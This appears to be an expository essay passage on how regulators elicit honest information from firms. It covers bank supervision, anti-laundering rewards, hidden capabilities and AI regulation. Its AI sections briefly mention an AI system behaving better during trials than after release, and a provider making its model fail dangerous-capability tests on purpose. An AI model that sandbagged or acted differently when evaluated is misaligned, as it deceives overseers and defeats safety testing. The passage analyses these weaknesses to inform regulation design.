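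Prescott (2008), in *Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?*, argues that publishing what supervisors learn about banks would make that information harder to collect. Prescott and Slivinski (2009), in *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure*, explain that a bank that reports a problem already has to deal with the supervisor. If the supervisor publishes its findings, the bank also faces the market's reaction. This added burden falls on weak banks, whose information the supervisor needs most.

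For example, suppose a bank has bad loans. If it admits this, the supervisor orders repairs that cost it 2. If it hides the loans, examiners find them half the time, and the bank then pays for the repairs plus a penalty of 3. Hiding the loans costs 2.5 on average, so the bank admits them. Now suppose the supervisor publishes what it knows, and bad news costs the bank another 4 in the market. Admitting the loans now costs 6, while hiding them costs 9 half the time, or 4.5 on average, so the bank hides them. To get the bank to admit them again, the supervisor would have to double the penalty to 6 or find hidden loans two times in three.

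Prescott and Slivinski point out that ratings would still become known if banks could choose whether to publish them, because banks with good ratings would reveal them and others would infer that silent banks had bad ones. A supervisor that wants to keep ratings confidential must therefore also forbid banks to reveal them.

In *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt object that Prescott leaves out the benefits of publication, such as investor pressure on badly run banks. Where those benefits exist, they would publish and raise the penalty for misleading the supervisor, which in the example means a penalty of 6.

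Mehran and Spatt also want publication because it would open the supervisors' work to scrutiny. They say examiners often delay a downgrade for several quarters because they fear being wrong or expect the bank's managers to challenge them. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors struggled for more than 18 months before it failed in 2023, and the public learned of its condition only when it collapsed. But Mehran and Spatt concede that publishing the supervisors' assessments probably would not have saved the bank, because the assessments were inadequate.

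They dismiss the fear that publication would cause bank runs, because no run followed a 2024 leak showing that 11 of 22 large banks had only a "fair" rating for operational risk and governance. However, the leaked figure did not identify any bank, so the absence of a run is weak evidence about what would happen if supervisors published ratings by name.

Confidentiality is also less complete than Prescott's argument assumes, because outsiders can often see what the supervisor does. Berlin (2015), in *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, considers a supervisor that keeps its findings secret but must order weak banks to raise capital, and investors can see those orders. A weak bank will admit its condition only if the supervisor sometimes excuses it from raising capital. Let m be the probability that the supervisor's own analysis exposes a lie. If banks that appear strong never have to raise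 capital, the supervisor must excuse at least a fraction 1 − m of the weak banks that admit their condition. If m is 0.7, that is at least three in ten. Investors know that some weak banks are excused, so they charge more for lending to banks.

Publication has drawbacks in Berlin's model too, since the supervisor has to monitor more and demands too much capital. Publication is better when the supervisor's own analysis is relatively inaccurate, because secrecy then requires too much leniency. A firm dealing with an intermediary has the same reason not to rely on the promise of confidentiality alone, because rivals may be able to infer what was in the report from the regulator's response to the summary.

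How much to publish also depends on the purpose of the examination. In 2009 American supervisors tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a deeper recession, and published each bank's results. Prescott and Slivinski support this because the aim was to reassure investors, which secret results could not do. Chaigneau, in the Smith School of Business' *Stress Tests*, would have the regulator withhold bank-level results in good times, to avoid starting runs on weaker banks, and publish them in a crisis.

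American practice is moving towards wider sharing of supervisory findings, but not towards publishing them. In August 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, proposed to relax its confidentiality rules. Orrick's *OCC proposes to overhaul rules governing disclosure of confidential supervisory information* (2026) lists six cases in which banks could share findings without prior approval, including with possible merger partners and with non-profit bodies that aggregate data. None of the six allows a bank to tell the public. In its bulletin on the proposal, *Bank Supervision* (2026), the OCC still describes protection from public disclosure as necessary for candid exchanges with banks.

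### Paying for accurate reports

Rewards, like penalties, can make candour worthwhile. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) studies rewards for competing banks that look for money launderers. Each bank sees only part of a chain of transfers, so the banks could catch more launderers by pooling what they know. In the paper's model, each bank trains a detection system on its own data and sends the system's settings to a coordinator, which combines them without seeing the transactions.

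All the banks benefit when the combined system catches a launderer, but each bank has to support investigations of its own customers, and rivals may learn something about its business from what it submits. Each bank is therefore tempted to play down its suspicions.

The proposed reward depends on how accurate a bank's suspicions turn out to be. If a bank reports a probability r that a transfer is illegal, it later earns a score of 1 − (r − y)², where y is 1 if the transfer was illegal and 0 if it was not. A bank that believes the probability is 0.6 expects to score 0.76 if it reports 0.6, and 0.75 if it reports 0.5. Honesty always gives the highest expected score, but the reward must also be large enough to cover the bank's costs. Ni and colleagues' condition for honest reporting is

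V₀P/(1 − γ) > c + κI.

Here V₀ is the value of catching an illegal transfer immediately, P is the probability that a transfer is illegal, and γ, between 0 and 1, is higher when the value of detection fades more slowly. The bank's compliance cost is c, I is the amount of information the report reveals about the bank's data, and κ is the harm per unit of that information.

Suppose V₀ is 100 and one transfer in 200 is illegal. With γ at 0.9, the left side is 5, so the condition holds for a bank with a compliance cost of 2 and a leakage cost of 1. With γ at 0.5, the left side is 1 and the condition fails.

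The result depends on the truth coming out whatever the bank reports. If investigators looked only at transfers that a bank had flagged, a bank could avoid a bad score by flagging nothing. The result also depends on no bank having much influence over the combined system. Investigations depend on what all the banks report, so a bank with little influence avoids few of them by understating its suspicions. If all banks have equal weight, investigations rise in proportion to the average reported suspicion, and one investigation harms a bank as much as losing one point of score, then each of m banks does best by understating its suspicion by 1/(2m). This is 0.01 with 50 banks but about 0.17 with three.

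Ni and colleagues compare this scheme with no sharing, voluntary sharing without rewards, and compulsory full sharing. If close monitoring drives away enough customers, voluntary sharing without rewards is worse than no sharing, because the banks understate their suspicions so much that the combined system is less accurate than the ones they would have built honestly on their own. They also still pay for compliance. If monitoring drives away even more customers, compulsory sharing does worse than sharing with rewards.

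So in this result the voluntary scheme does worse than no sharing, despite the paper's title. The model assumes that banks in the compulsory scheme report everything they know, which a law cannot guarantee. If banks had to take part but were not candid, the scheme would be more like the voluntary one. In the simulations, welfare reaches 54 per cent of the best possible level with no sharing, 56 per cent with compulsory sharing and 87 per cent with rewards.

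These figures come from synthetic data, and a separate test on the same kind of data gave less dramatic results. Banks that did not share missed 21.9 per cent of illegal transfers. When they shared but reduced their systems' sensitivity by a fifth, they missed 19.8 per cent, so even dishonest sharing helped a little. Honest sharing cut the figure to 10.4 per cent but raised false alarms from 2.8 to 5.7 per cent of legal transfers. If one transfer in 200 is illegal, then for every 10,000 transfers, honest sharing catches about six more illegal ones than not sharing and wrongly flags about 290 more legal ones.

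### Totals that cover only a few firms

An intermediary can also report a single figure for many firms. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) cites the Federal Reserve's finding that roughly 80 per cent of banks with more than $100 billion in assets were well managed. Such a figure can help a regulator set an industry-wide rule, but not decide which firm to license. Firms may also report more freely if the intermediary publishes only totals, but a total protects them only if it covers enough firms.

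Suppose three plants discharge 20, 30 and 70 tonnes of a pollutant, and the intermediary publishes the total, 120. The first plant can subtract its own 20 and learn that the other two discharge 100 between them. If it can guess the second plant's figure to within 5 tonnes, it knows the third's to within 5 tonnes. If the first two plants share their figures, they can work out the third's exactly. Publishing the average, 40, reveals just as much, because anyone can multiply it by three.

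A total reveals less about each firm when it covers more firms. If the firms' figures are independent and follow the same bell curve, a firm that subtracts its own figure from the total cuts its typical error in guessing a particular rival's figure by 29 per cent when there are three firms, and by 5 per cent when there are eleven. But having more firms may not help much if one of them dominates. If three plants discharge 4, 6 and 110 tonnes, the 6-tonne plant can subtract its own figure from the total and get 114, which is less than 4 per cent above the largest plant's true figure. Adding several more tiny plants would barely change this.

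Pass rates can be just as revealing. If only one of three plants passes an inspection, that plant knows the other two failed. If all the plants pass or all fail, the rate reveals every result, however many plants there are. Comparing successive totals can also expose a firm. If a fourth plant joins and the total rises from 120 to 165 tonnes, the new plant probably discharges about 45 tonnes. An intermediary should therefore set a minimum number of firms, limit any one firm's share of the total, and check each total against earlier ones before releasing it.

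If the regulator has already inspected two of the three plants, it too can subtract their figures from the total to get the third plant's. That plant then has the same reason to misreport as if it were reporting to the regulator directly. A firm in a small group also has more influence over the result. If the regulator sets an industry-wide limit based on the average reported cost, a plant that overstates its cost by $9 raises the average by $3 when there are three plants, but by 18 cents when there are 50.

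## When the secret is what the firm's technology can do

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a chemical plant's reactors could make a banned pesticide. A plant with this *capability* can demonstrate it by making a batch, or hide it, for example by running the reactors too cool during the test. A plant without the capability can't prove that it lacks it by failing the test, because a capable plant can fail just as convincingly.

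A demonstration is hard evidence of capability, because an incapable firm cannot give one. But an incapable firm cannot prove that it is incapable, so complete provability does not hold. The same is true of degrees of capability. A plant that can cut its emissions by 60 per cent can demonstrate a cut of 60, 40 or 20 per cent. A plant that can manage only 40 per cent cannot demonstrate 60, but it also cannot prove that 40 is its limit, since the more capable plant could demonstrate the same cut.

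Physical limits sometimes help a firm prove that it lacks a capability. If making the pesticide takes a pressure vessel the size of a house, a plant can easily show that it doesn't have one. The evidence is most one-sided when the capability lies in know-how or software, which an inspector can't see.

### When a good rule relies on firms understating

When a firm's claims can't be verified, a designer loses nothing by considering only schemes in which the firm reports honestly. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) give a condition under which this is still true when the messages a firm can send depend on its type. The condition is that if type A can pose as type B, and B can pose as type C, then A can also pose as C. Capability usually meets this condition, because a plant that can hide some of its ability can generally hide more.

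The exception is when a firm can hide a little of its capability but not a lot. Suppose capability comes in grades 1, 2 and 3, and inspectors would notice any firm that performed more than one grade below its true level. Every firm wants approval, and the regulator wants to approve grades 1 and 2 but not grade 3. If it approves every firm that performs at grade 1 or 2, grade 3 firms will perform at grade 2 and get through. If it approves only firms that perform at grade 1, grade 2 firms will perform at grade 1 and get through, but grade 3 firms cannot drop that far without being noticed, so the regulator approves exactly the firms it wants.

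This rule works only because grade 2 firms lie. No scheme in which firms report truthfully can match it, because such a scheme would have to approve firms that report grade 2, and grade 3 firms would then report grade 2 as well. A regulator that expects firms to hold back somewhat in a test should therefore set the threshold below the level it is worried about.

### The approval example when capability is the danger

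In the approval example, 40 per cent of plants were safe and could prove it. If "safe" instead means "not capable of making the pesticide", the dangerous plants have the evidence and the safe ones have none. Nothing else changes. The regulator still gains 1 from approving a safe plant and loses 1 from approving a dangerous one, and every firm still wants approval.

Let p_N be the probability of approval for a plant without the capability and p_C the probability for a plant with it. A capable plant can send any message that an incapable one can, so

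p_C ≥ p_N.

The regulator will follow a recommendation to approve only if

0.4 p_N ≥ 0.6 p_C.

Both conditions hold only if the two probabilities are zero, so the regulator refuses every applicant. When safe plants had certificates, an intermediary could get 80 per cent of applicants approved.

Only the firms that the regulator wants to refuse can prove anything, so any rule that favoured safe plants would fail Whitmeyer and Zhang's condition on provable sets, as the equipment grant did.

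Approval is therefore never evidence that a plant lacks the capability. Under any rule an intermediary could run, including one with finer categories or added noise, at most 40 per cent of approved plants would lack it, which is the share among all applicants.

A more optimistic regulator has the same problem in reverse. If 70 per cent of plants lacked the capability, a regulator with no further information would approve every plant. An intermediary could not help it screen out the capable 30 per cent, because any rule that refused some plants would refuse incapable ones at least as often as capable ones.

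### When the regulator wants capable firms

The problem disappears if the regulator wants to reward the capability. Suppose it is awarding a contract to clean up a contaminated site, and 60 per cent of firms have the technology to do it. The regulator gains 1 from hiring a capable firm and loses 2 from hiring an incapable one. With no information, it would hire no one, because the expected payoff is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2.

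Capable firms can change the regulator's mind by demonstrating the technology, and they will, because they get nothing if they stay silent. The regulator then hires every firm that demonstrates it and no others, which gives the regulator a payoff of 0.6. It doesn't need an intermediary unless the demonstration would reveal a trade secret.

A designer should therefore ask how the regulator will treat a capable firm before deciding how to collect the evidence. Sometimes one agency wants to reward a capability and another wants to restrict it. If a firm tells the licensing office that it lacks a technology, then demonstrates that technology to win a contract or impress customers, it may have to explain its earlier report.

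### Catching firms that hide a capability

A regulator that fears a capability can do better if hiding it is risky. Suppose approval is worth 10 to a firm. Once an approved plant is running, a capability that it has hidden comes to light with probability 0.25. The firm then pays a fine of 20 but keeps its approval. Hiding is therefore worth

10 − 0.25 × 20 = 5.

Suppose the intermediary recommends approval for every firm that reports no capability and for half of those that admit to one. Admitting a capability is then also worth 5, so capable firms are willing to be honest. The regulator gets 0.4 − 0.6 × ½ = 0.1, up from 0.

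The regulator needs the intermediary for this unless it can commit to approving half the firms that admit having the capability. If firms reported directly to the regulator, it would refuse every firm that admitted the capability, so all capable firms would hide it. Knowing this, the regulator would refuse every firm.

The table shows how the result depends on the chance of detection when the fine is 20.

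| Chance of detection | Expected fine | Share of capable firms approved | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | None, because the regulator refuses everyone | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 40% | 8 | 20% | 0.28 |
| 50% | 10 | None | 0.40 |

The regulator gains nothing until the expected fine passes about 3.3. To separate the two types completely, it needs an expected fine of 10, the full value of approval. With a detection probability of 0.25, that means a fine of 40, which many firms could not pay. But if the regulator withdraws the approval early enough that the firm loses the whole 10, hiding is worth only 0.75 × 10 − 5 = 2.5. The intermediary then needs to recommend only a quarter of the firms that confess, and the regulator's payoff rises to 0.25.

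An intermediary that can test the technology itself can do more than one that only reads reports. Suppose it tests every plant that reports no capability before making its recommendation, and the test exposes one capable plant in five. If exposure means refusal and a fine of 20, hiding is worth

0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 20 = 0,

where the 5 is the value of hiding for a plant that gets past the test. Capable firms no longer gain by hiding, so the regulator can refuse all of them and approve all the others.

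Yet the test reveals very little by itself. If every capable plant hid its ability, a clean result would raise the chance that a plant was incapable only from 40 to about 45 per cent. The test works by deterring firms from lying, which requires a large fine that the firm believes it will have to pay. But it cannot wrongly expose an incapable plant, because such a plant could not make the pesticide even if it tried.

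### Standards based on what firms can achieve

Many environmental standards depend on what the regulator thinks the industry's technology can do. *Strategic responses to automobile emissions control* (Yao, 1988) analyses one case, car emissions, as a game. Car makers typically oppose tighter limits by arguing that the technology does not exist or costs too much. A manufacturer that has the technology can say this as easily as one that doesn't, and revealing what it can do invites a stricter limit.

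A manufacturer may still gain by revealing that it can meet a stricter limit, because the limit also applies to its rivals. Suppose meeting the limit would cost a capable manufacturer 3 and its less capable rival 8, and the rival's higher prices would send the capable manufacturer new business worth 5. The capable manufacturer would then gain 2 by demonstrating its technology. If both manufacturers were capable, neither would win business from the other and each would lose 3, so both would prefer to keep quiet. Emissions equipment suppliers have a simpler interest, because a limit that requires their product increases their sales. A regulator that suspects the whole industry of holding back should therefore talk to suppliers before it sets up an intermediary.

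*Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) models a regulator that sets a pollution limit for a firm and can pay to inspect its technology. The firm's type is the strictest limit it will accept. Under any stricter limit, the firm shuts down or moves elsewhere, and both sides get nothing. The model has no subsidies or fines. A clean firm is tempted to pose as a dirty one to get a laxer limit.

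In a simplified version, half the plants can operate under a limit of 1 tonne an hour, and the other half need 2. A plant gains 1 for every tonne allowed beyond what it needs. A plant in operation is worth 2 to the regulator, minus the square of the excess allowance. An inspection costs 0.4.

- If it sets a limit of 2 for everyone, it loses 0.5 on average compared with a regulator that knows each plant's type.
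- If it sets a limit of 1 for everyone, the dirty plants close and it loses 1.
- If it inspects every plant that claims to need 2, and sets a limit of 1 for the rest, it loses 0.2.
- If it inspects 80 per cent of the plants that claim to need 2, and sets a limit of 1.2 for the rest, it loses 0.18.

Random inspection does best because it saves some of the inspection cost. A clean plant gains 0.2 from the looser limit if it is honest. If it lies, it has a one-in-five chance of gaining 1, so lying is no better.

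With a continuous range of types and full commitment, Ahmadzadeh finds that the best rule divides firms into up to three groups. The cleanest firms all get the same limit and face no inspection. The dirtiest are allowed to close because keeping them open is not worthwhile. The regulator inspects firms in the middle at random and gives them laxer limits than they need, to reward them for not claiming to be even dirtier. The limit is laxest for firms whose reports an inspection has confirmed. The inspection would expose a cleaner firm that copied their report, so that firm could not get the laxest limit.

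This scheme requires the regulator to promise that it will inspect firms it expects to be honest and then let them pollute more than they need to. Ahmadzadeh therefore also considers regulators that can make only some of these promises.

A regulator that can commit to limits but not to inspections can still give itself a reason to inspect. In the example, it announces that a plant claiming to need 2 tonnes will get a limit of half a tonne, too low for any plant to operate, unless an inspection confirms the claim. Skipping the inspection would save the regulator 0.4 but lose it a plant worth 2, so it inspects. Ahmadzadeh proves that such a regulator does exactly as well as one that can commit to both limits and inspections but must either always or never inspect after a given report. In the example, the regulator loses 0.2.

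A regulator that can commit to inspections but not to limits may do worse. It has to inspect some dirty firms that it would rather let close, so that it is not tempted to relax the limit for the rest. If every firm is worth keeping open, this problem does not arise, and the regulator only needs to promise to inspect any firm that asks.

In the example, a regulator that can already commit to its limits gains only 0.02 from being able to promise random inspections, and it could gain at most that much by handing inspections to an intermediary. However, the model assumes that an inspection reveals the firm's type perfectly, so an inspector who sees a plant running badly to pass as a dirty one can still tell how cleanly it could run.

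### Firms that stop measuring

A firm can also avoid admitting a capability by never finding out whether it has one. Polinsky and Shavell (2012) make this argument about product risks. If firms must disclose whatever they learn, they may invest less in research and testing. If they cut back far enough, the public ends up with less information than it would have had without the duty to disclose.

Suppose firms in the detection example do not know whether they have the capability until they test for it. If the regulator fines only deliberate concealment, an untested firm can report that it knows of no capability and win approval worth 10 at no risk. No firm will test, so the regulator will learn nothing from the reports and will refuse everyone.

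If the fine applies to any undeclared capability, even one the firm didn't know about, an untested firm has a 0.6 chance of being capable, so it expects to pay 0.6 × 5 = 3 and is left with 7. A firm that tests gets 10 if it is incapable and 5 if it is capable, which also averages 7. Any cost of testing would then make the firm prefer not to test. If a test costs 0.3, the intermediary must raise the approval rate for firms that admit the capability from 50 to 55 per cent, which lowers the regulator's payoff from 0.1 to 0.07. If a test costs more than 1, the scheme is not worth running.

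Better detection can discourage testing too. In *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, Lee finds that a seller may test too little because a whistle-blower could leak a bad result. But the seller may also test too much, in secret, so that it can drop or repair a harmful product before the public finds out. In *Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*, Friehe and Schulte consider firms that need a regulator's approval and also face liability for harm. These firms may test too little when they are not fully liable, and too much under either full or limited liability.

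A firm's incentive to test also depends on whether outsiders can see how much it tests. Suppose a product is worth 1 or 0 to buyers with equal probability, and firms reveal good results but hide bad ones. If buyers think half of all firms have tested but cannot tell which, they value a silent firm's product at 1/3. A firm that tests secretly then gets 1 if the result is good and 1/3 if it is bad. Its expected revenue is 2/3, twice what it would get without testing. If buyers can see who has tested, they value an untested product at 1/2 and treat silence from a tested firm as proof of a bad result. Expected revenue is then 1/2 whether or not the firm tests.

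Elisabeth Schulte calls this kind of effect an "opacity feedback" in an abstract in Paderborn University's *SEAM* seminar notice. Schulte finds that the feedback can lead firms to test more when disclosure is compulsory than when it is voluntary, contrary to the usual view that firms test more when they can keep bad results to themselves. An intermediary that publishes a list of the firms it has tested may therefore discourage others from coming forward, even if it keeps every result confidential.

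### When the regulator should leave a model unread

In *Regulating a Model*, Leitner and Yilmaz (2017) study a regulator that relies on banks' own risk models. They cite evidence that German banks reported lower default probabilities for loans when those estimates determined their capital requirements, even though those loans defaulted more often. Leitner and Yilmaz show that trying to prevent this by reading every model a bank has can make the regulator worse off, even if reading the models costs nothing.

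In their example, a bank that owes $1 wants to invest $1 in a project. There are four equally likely states of the world. The regulator cares about the project's total value, while the bank cares only about its shareholders, who gain when losses fall on lenders.

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total value of the project | −0.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Gain to shareholders | −0.17 | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.6 |

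The bank can build a detailed model that identifies the state, a crude model that shows only whether it is state 1, or both. If the regulator reads everything, a bank with the detailed model can invest only in state 4, and its shareholders get 0.15 on average. With only the crude model, it can invest in states 2, 3 and 4, because the project is worth slightly more than it costs on average across those states. Shareholders then get 0.185, so the bank builds only the crude model, and the average total value is 0.05.

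If the regulator promises to read only the crude model, the bank builds both. The regulator permits investment unless the state is 1, and the bank uses the detailed model to avoid investing in state 3, where its shareholders would lose. Limiting what the regulator learns makes both sides better off, raising the total value to 0.10 and the shareholders' gain to 0.205.

If the bank owes only $0.8, its shareholders have less to gain from shifting losses to lenders, and the detailed model is worth more to them than the crude one, even if the regulator reads it. The regulator should therefore read everything, for a total value of 0.15. Leitner and Yilmaz find that, in general, close monitoring is best for banks that gain either a lot or very little from having better information, and that the regulator should monitor less only for the banks in between. Banks that gain a lot will build good models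 even when closely monitored, while banks that gain very little would build them only if the regulator hardly ever looked, so it would learn little from them.

An intermediary could enforce the promise not to read the detailed model. It might achieve more by reading both models and recommending refusal for any bank that has not built the detailed one. The bank would then build it, because 0.15 is better than nothing, and the intermediary could recommend investment in state 4 alone. The regulator could not make this threat itself, because once it saw a crude model that ruled out state 1, it would want to let the bank invest. The scheme works only if the intermediary has the expertise to recognise a deliberately crude model and the bank cannot take its crude model straight to the regulator.

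Someone other than the firm could also do the measuring. *Regulation and Responsible Innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2025) compares investigation by firms, which can look for harm early but must divert resources from innovation, with investigation by regulators, which usually see a product only once it is on the market. It finds that having the regulator do all the investigating is sometimes efficient. An intermediary with its own laboratory and early access to the product could avoid the delay, and could learn about the product even if the firm chose not to test it.

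### When firms and regulators disagree about the risk

Sometimes nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and the firm's private information is its opinion of the danger. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025) models a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society about the harm its AI system might do to people who don't use it. The developer can release the system to everyone or try it on a limited group of users first.

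Suppose the system is worth 10 to its users and will do harm of either 2 or 22. Society thinks the two are equally likely, so it expects harm of 12 and would rather not release the system untested. The developer thinks the chance of serious harm is only 0.2, so it expects harm of 6 and would release it.

Economists usually recommend a tax equal to the harm (a *Pigouvian tax*). If the tax is charged after the harm happens, the developer expects to pay 6 and releases the system anyway. Doubling the tax would stop this developer but not a more optimistic one that expected harm of 3. The regulator can't choose the right multiple without knowing the developer's beliefs, which the developer can't prove and has reason to misstate.

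A tax based on society's own estimate of the harm would stop the immediate release but could lead to too much experimentation. Suppose a trial would reveal the true harm, and the tax would then be either 2 or 22. The developer thinks it has a 0.8 chance of making 8 after the trial, so the trial is worth 6.4 to it. Society thinks the chance is 0.5 and values the trial at 4. The developer would therefore run a trial that cost 5, including the harm to the public during it, although society would rather it did not.

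Guerreiro and colleagues show that a two-stage rule achieves what society would choose. The regulator first either approves the system or requires a trial and sets the number of users. After a trial, it uses the results to decide whether to allow a full release. The developer does not have to report its beliefs, so it has nothing to lie about. Financial regulators use a similar approach, called a *regulatory sandbox*. The UK Financial Conduct Authority set one up in 2015, and more than 50 other regulators have followed.

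The rule works in the model because the results of the trial are public and the regulator can withdraw the system if those results are bad. It is less reliable if the developer can make the system behave better during the trial than it will later. It also would not help much with harm that appears only after millions of people are using the system. Finally, the rule depends on how accurate the regulator's own estimate of the risk is, because it ignores the developer's opinion even when the developer is right.

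### Licences that make non-compliant firms stay away

A regulator may not need to identify non-compliant firms if it can make the market unprofitable for them. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) study a market in which AI providers pay a fee to enter and choose from a set of licences. Each licence sets the price a provider may charge, depending on how its model performs in tests. The regulator sees the test results but not the inside of the model.

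For example, suppose the fee is 8, and a licence lets the provider earn 10 if its model answers a randomly chosen test question correctly, and nothing otherwise. A provider whose model is right 90 per cent of the time expects to earn 9 and enters, while one whose model is right 70 per cent of the time expects to earn 7 and stays away. The licence keeps out every provider with an accuracy of 80 per cent or less without requiring any of them to report anything.

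Singh and colleagues prove exactly which requirements a regulator can enforce in this way. A set of licences can keep out every non-compliant provider and attract every compliant one if and only if the set of non-compliant patterns of test results is closed (it includes its own boundary) and convex (any random mixture of two non-compliant patterns is also non-compliant). Statisticians call a closed, convex set of probability distributions a *credal set*.

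A checklist of requirements can easily fail this test. Suppose a model must be more than 75 per cent accurate on each of two tasks, which the tests cover equally. One model scores 90 per cent on the first task and 70 on the second, and another scores 70 and 90, so neither complies. But a provider that tosses a coin to choose which model answers each question will score 80 per cent on both tasks, which does comply. The mixture's expected earnings from any licence are the average of the two models' earnings, so a licence that is unprofitable for both models is also unprofitable for the mixture. The regulator therefore cannot offer a licence that attracts a provider with the mixture without also attracting a provider with at least one of the failing models.

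The regulator can solve this by treating every mixture of non-compliant models as non-compliant, but then some providers that are well above the thresholds will stay out. In this example, a provider would need scores that added up to more than 175, so one that scored 85 per cent on both tasks would stay out, although only 75 is required on each. Singh and colleagues point out that many common measures have the same problem, including fairness between subgroups and accuracy for the worst-served group. A regulator that relies on licences should therefore prefer one overall score to a list of separate thresholds, as long as the score captures what the regulator cares about. The score must also meet another condition, roughly that a mixture never scores higher than the better of its two parts.

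Licences work less well when the regulator wants to keep out a dangerous capability. The regulator could offer a licence that paid 10 when a model failed at a dangerous task and nothing when it succeeded. With a fee of 8, this would attract only providers whose models succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time in the test. But a provider with a more capable model could make it fail on purpose and buy the licence. That provider would be compliant under Singh and colleagues' theorem, which defines a provider's type by the results it produces. The licence would be more useful if the regulator took its evidence from ordinary use, where a provider that held its model back would also disappoint its customers. This would still work only for capabilities that customers want.

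## Control what competitors learn

Competitors often learn what is in a summary meant for the regulator, either because the regulator publishes it or because they can infer it from what the regulator does next. In the boiler example, the intermediary protected the plant by leaving the burner design out of the summary. Leaving out such details may not be enough, because a rival can learn something just from knowing that a firm had something to report.

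### What a warning tells a rival

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models an AI laboratory that has found proof of a dangerous capability in its own system. If it publishes a warning, software companies and other defenders can protect themselves. But advanced laboratories find such dangers more often than others, so a rival that reads the warning infers that the laboratory has probably made progress. The rival may then speed up its own research, which makes an accident more likely.

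In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that the public record does not show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule, and that Anthropic published benchmark results with it, so rivals did not have to infer its progress from the warning alone. There is clearer evidence that laboratories respond to news of progress in general. OpenAI says it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

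In Ding's numerical example, one evaluation in five finds proof of a hazard. Of the laboratories with such proof, 70 per cent are advanced, which means they have passed a technical milestone but a rival could still catch up. Of those without proof, only 10 per cent are advanced. A rival that speeds up gains 10 if the laboratory is advanced and nothing otherwise. Either way it loses 3, plus another 3 in expected accident losses if the hazard is real. After a warning, the rival gains by speeding up only if the chance that the laboratory is advanced is above 60 per cent. Without any news, that chance is 22 per cent, so the rival keeps to its planned pace.

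A warning is worth b to the laboratory, including its own benefit from a lower accident risk and any reward for reporting. To prepare the warning, the laboratory has to validate the finding and remove details that would help attackers. This costs between 0 and 12, with all values equally likely. If the rival speeds up, an advanced laboratory loses 3, because it has a valuable lead to protect, and any other laboratory loses 1.

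Let b be 4. If the rival ignored warnings, advanced laboratories would report as often as the others. Advanced laboratories would then send 70 per cent of warnings, so the rival would want to speed up. If the rival always sped up, advanced laboratories would report only when preparation cost less than 1, while the others would report whenever it cost less than 3. Advanced laboratories would then send only 44 per cent of warnings, so the rival would not want to speed up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up just often enough to keep advanced laboratories' share of warnings at 60 per cent, at which it is indifferent between speeding up and not.

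In general, let q be the share of laboratories with proof that are advanced, u the share at which the rival is indifferent, and K_H and K_L the losses that an advanced laboratory and any other laboratory suffer if the rival speeds up. The probability that a warning leads the rival to speed up, which Ding calls pursuit, is

x = 0 if q ≤ u,

x = min(1, b/b†) if q > u, where b† = K_H + (1 − q)u(K_H − K_L)/(q − u).

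In the example, b† is 6.6, so 60.61 per cent of warnings trigger pursuit. Among laboratories with positive findings, 18.18 per cent of the advanced ones report, compared with 28.28 per cent of the others. If preparing a warning would cost a laboratory 3, it reports when it is not advanced but stays silent when it is, even though the evidence is the same.

Each warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, and each pursuit raises it by 4. At this rate of pursuit, warnings reduce the overall probability by only 0.0244 percentage points, from a starting level of 3.6 per cent. Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, and they are not estimates for any real laboratory.

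### Why rewards for reporting can backfire

A regulator that pays too much for warnings can make an accident more likely than if nobody could issue them. In the example, a laboratory's return from a warning is 4, of which 0.75 comes from its own interest in avoiding an accident and the rest from a reward. If a larger reward raises the return to 7, a third of advanced laboratories and half of the others report. The rival then speeds up after every warning, and the probability of an accident is 0.0767 points higher than it would be without warnings.

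This could not happen in Ding's model without a reward. If a laboratory's only gain from a warning is a lower risk of accident, it will not spend resources preparing one, and risk its lead, unless it expects the warning to reduce that risk even after the rival responds. A reward gives it another reason to report. Favourable publicity does too, so a regulator can't assume that an unpaid laboratory is reporting only for safety's sake.

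The reward that minimises accidents in the example is 1.725, which brings the return to 2.475. Once the return exceeds 4.95, public warnings do more harm than good. The regulator could easily miss the change, because all the warnings are true and the share that comes from advanced laboratories stays at 60 per cent as the return rises from 2.475 to 4.95. The regulator would have to watch how rivals react to see the effect. Ding finds that if rivals differ in how much it costs them to speed up, the share rises with the reward, but by less than it would if the rivals did not react.

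Compulsory publication would not solve the problem. If every laboratory had to publish its findings, 70 per cent of warnings would come from advanced laboratories and the rival would always speed up. On the example's figures, this would raise the probability of an accident by 0.2 points.

### Adding a confidential channel

An intermediary can pass a finding to defenders without telling the rival. Ding adds confidential reports of this kind alongside public warnings and assumes they reach fewer defenders, so a confidential report lowers the probability of an accident by 2 points instead of 3. If the reward is the same for both, a laboratory's return is 3.75 from a confidential report and 4 from a public warning.

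An advanced laboratory gives up 0.25 by choosing the confidential channel and avoids an expected loss of 3x, where x is the rival's pursuit rate. If x were above 0.25/3, every advanced laboratory would report in confidence. Public warnings would then come only from the other laboratories, and the rival would have no reason to respond to them. So the pursuit rate settles at 0.25/3, or 8.33 per cent, down from 60.61 per cent. The probability of an accident falls by 0.1593 percentage points instead of 0.0244.

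Of the advanced laboratories that report, only about a third use the confidential channel, and no other laboratories do. Most of the improvement comes from public warnings, which have become safer because the rival responds to fewer of them.

The table applies Ding's formulas to several levels of return. The changes in accident probability are in percentage points.

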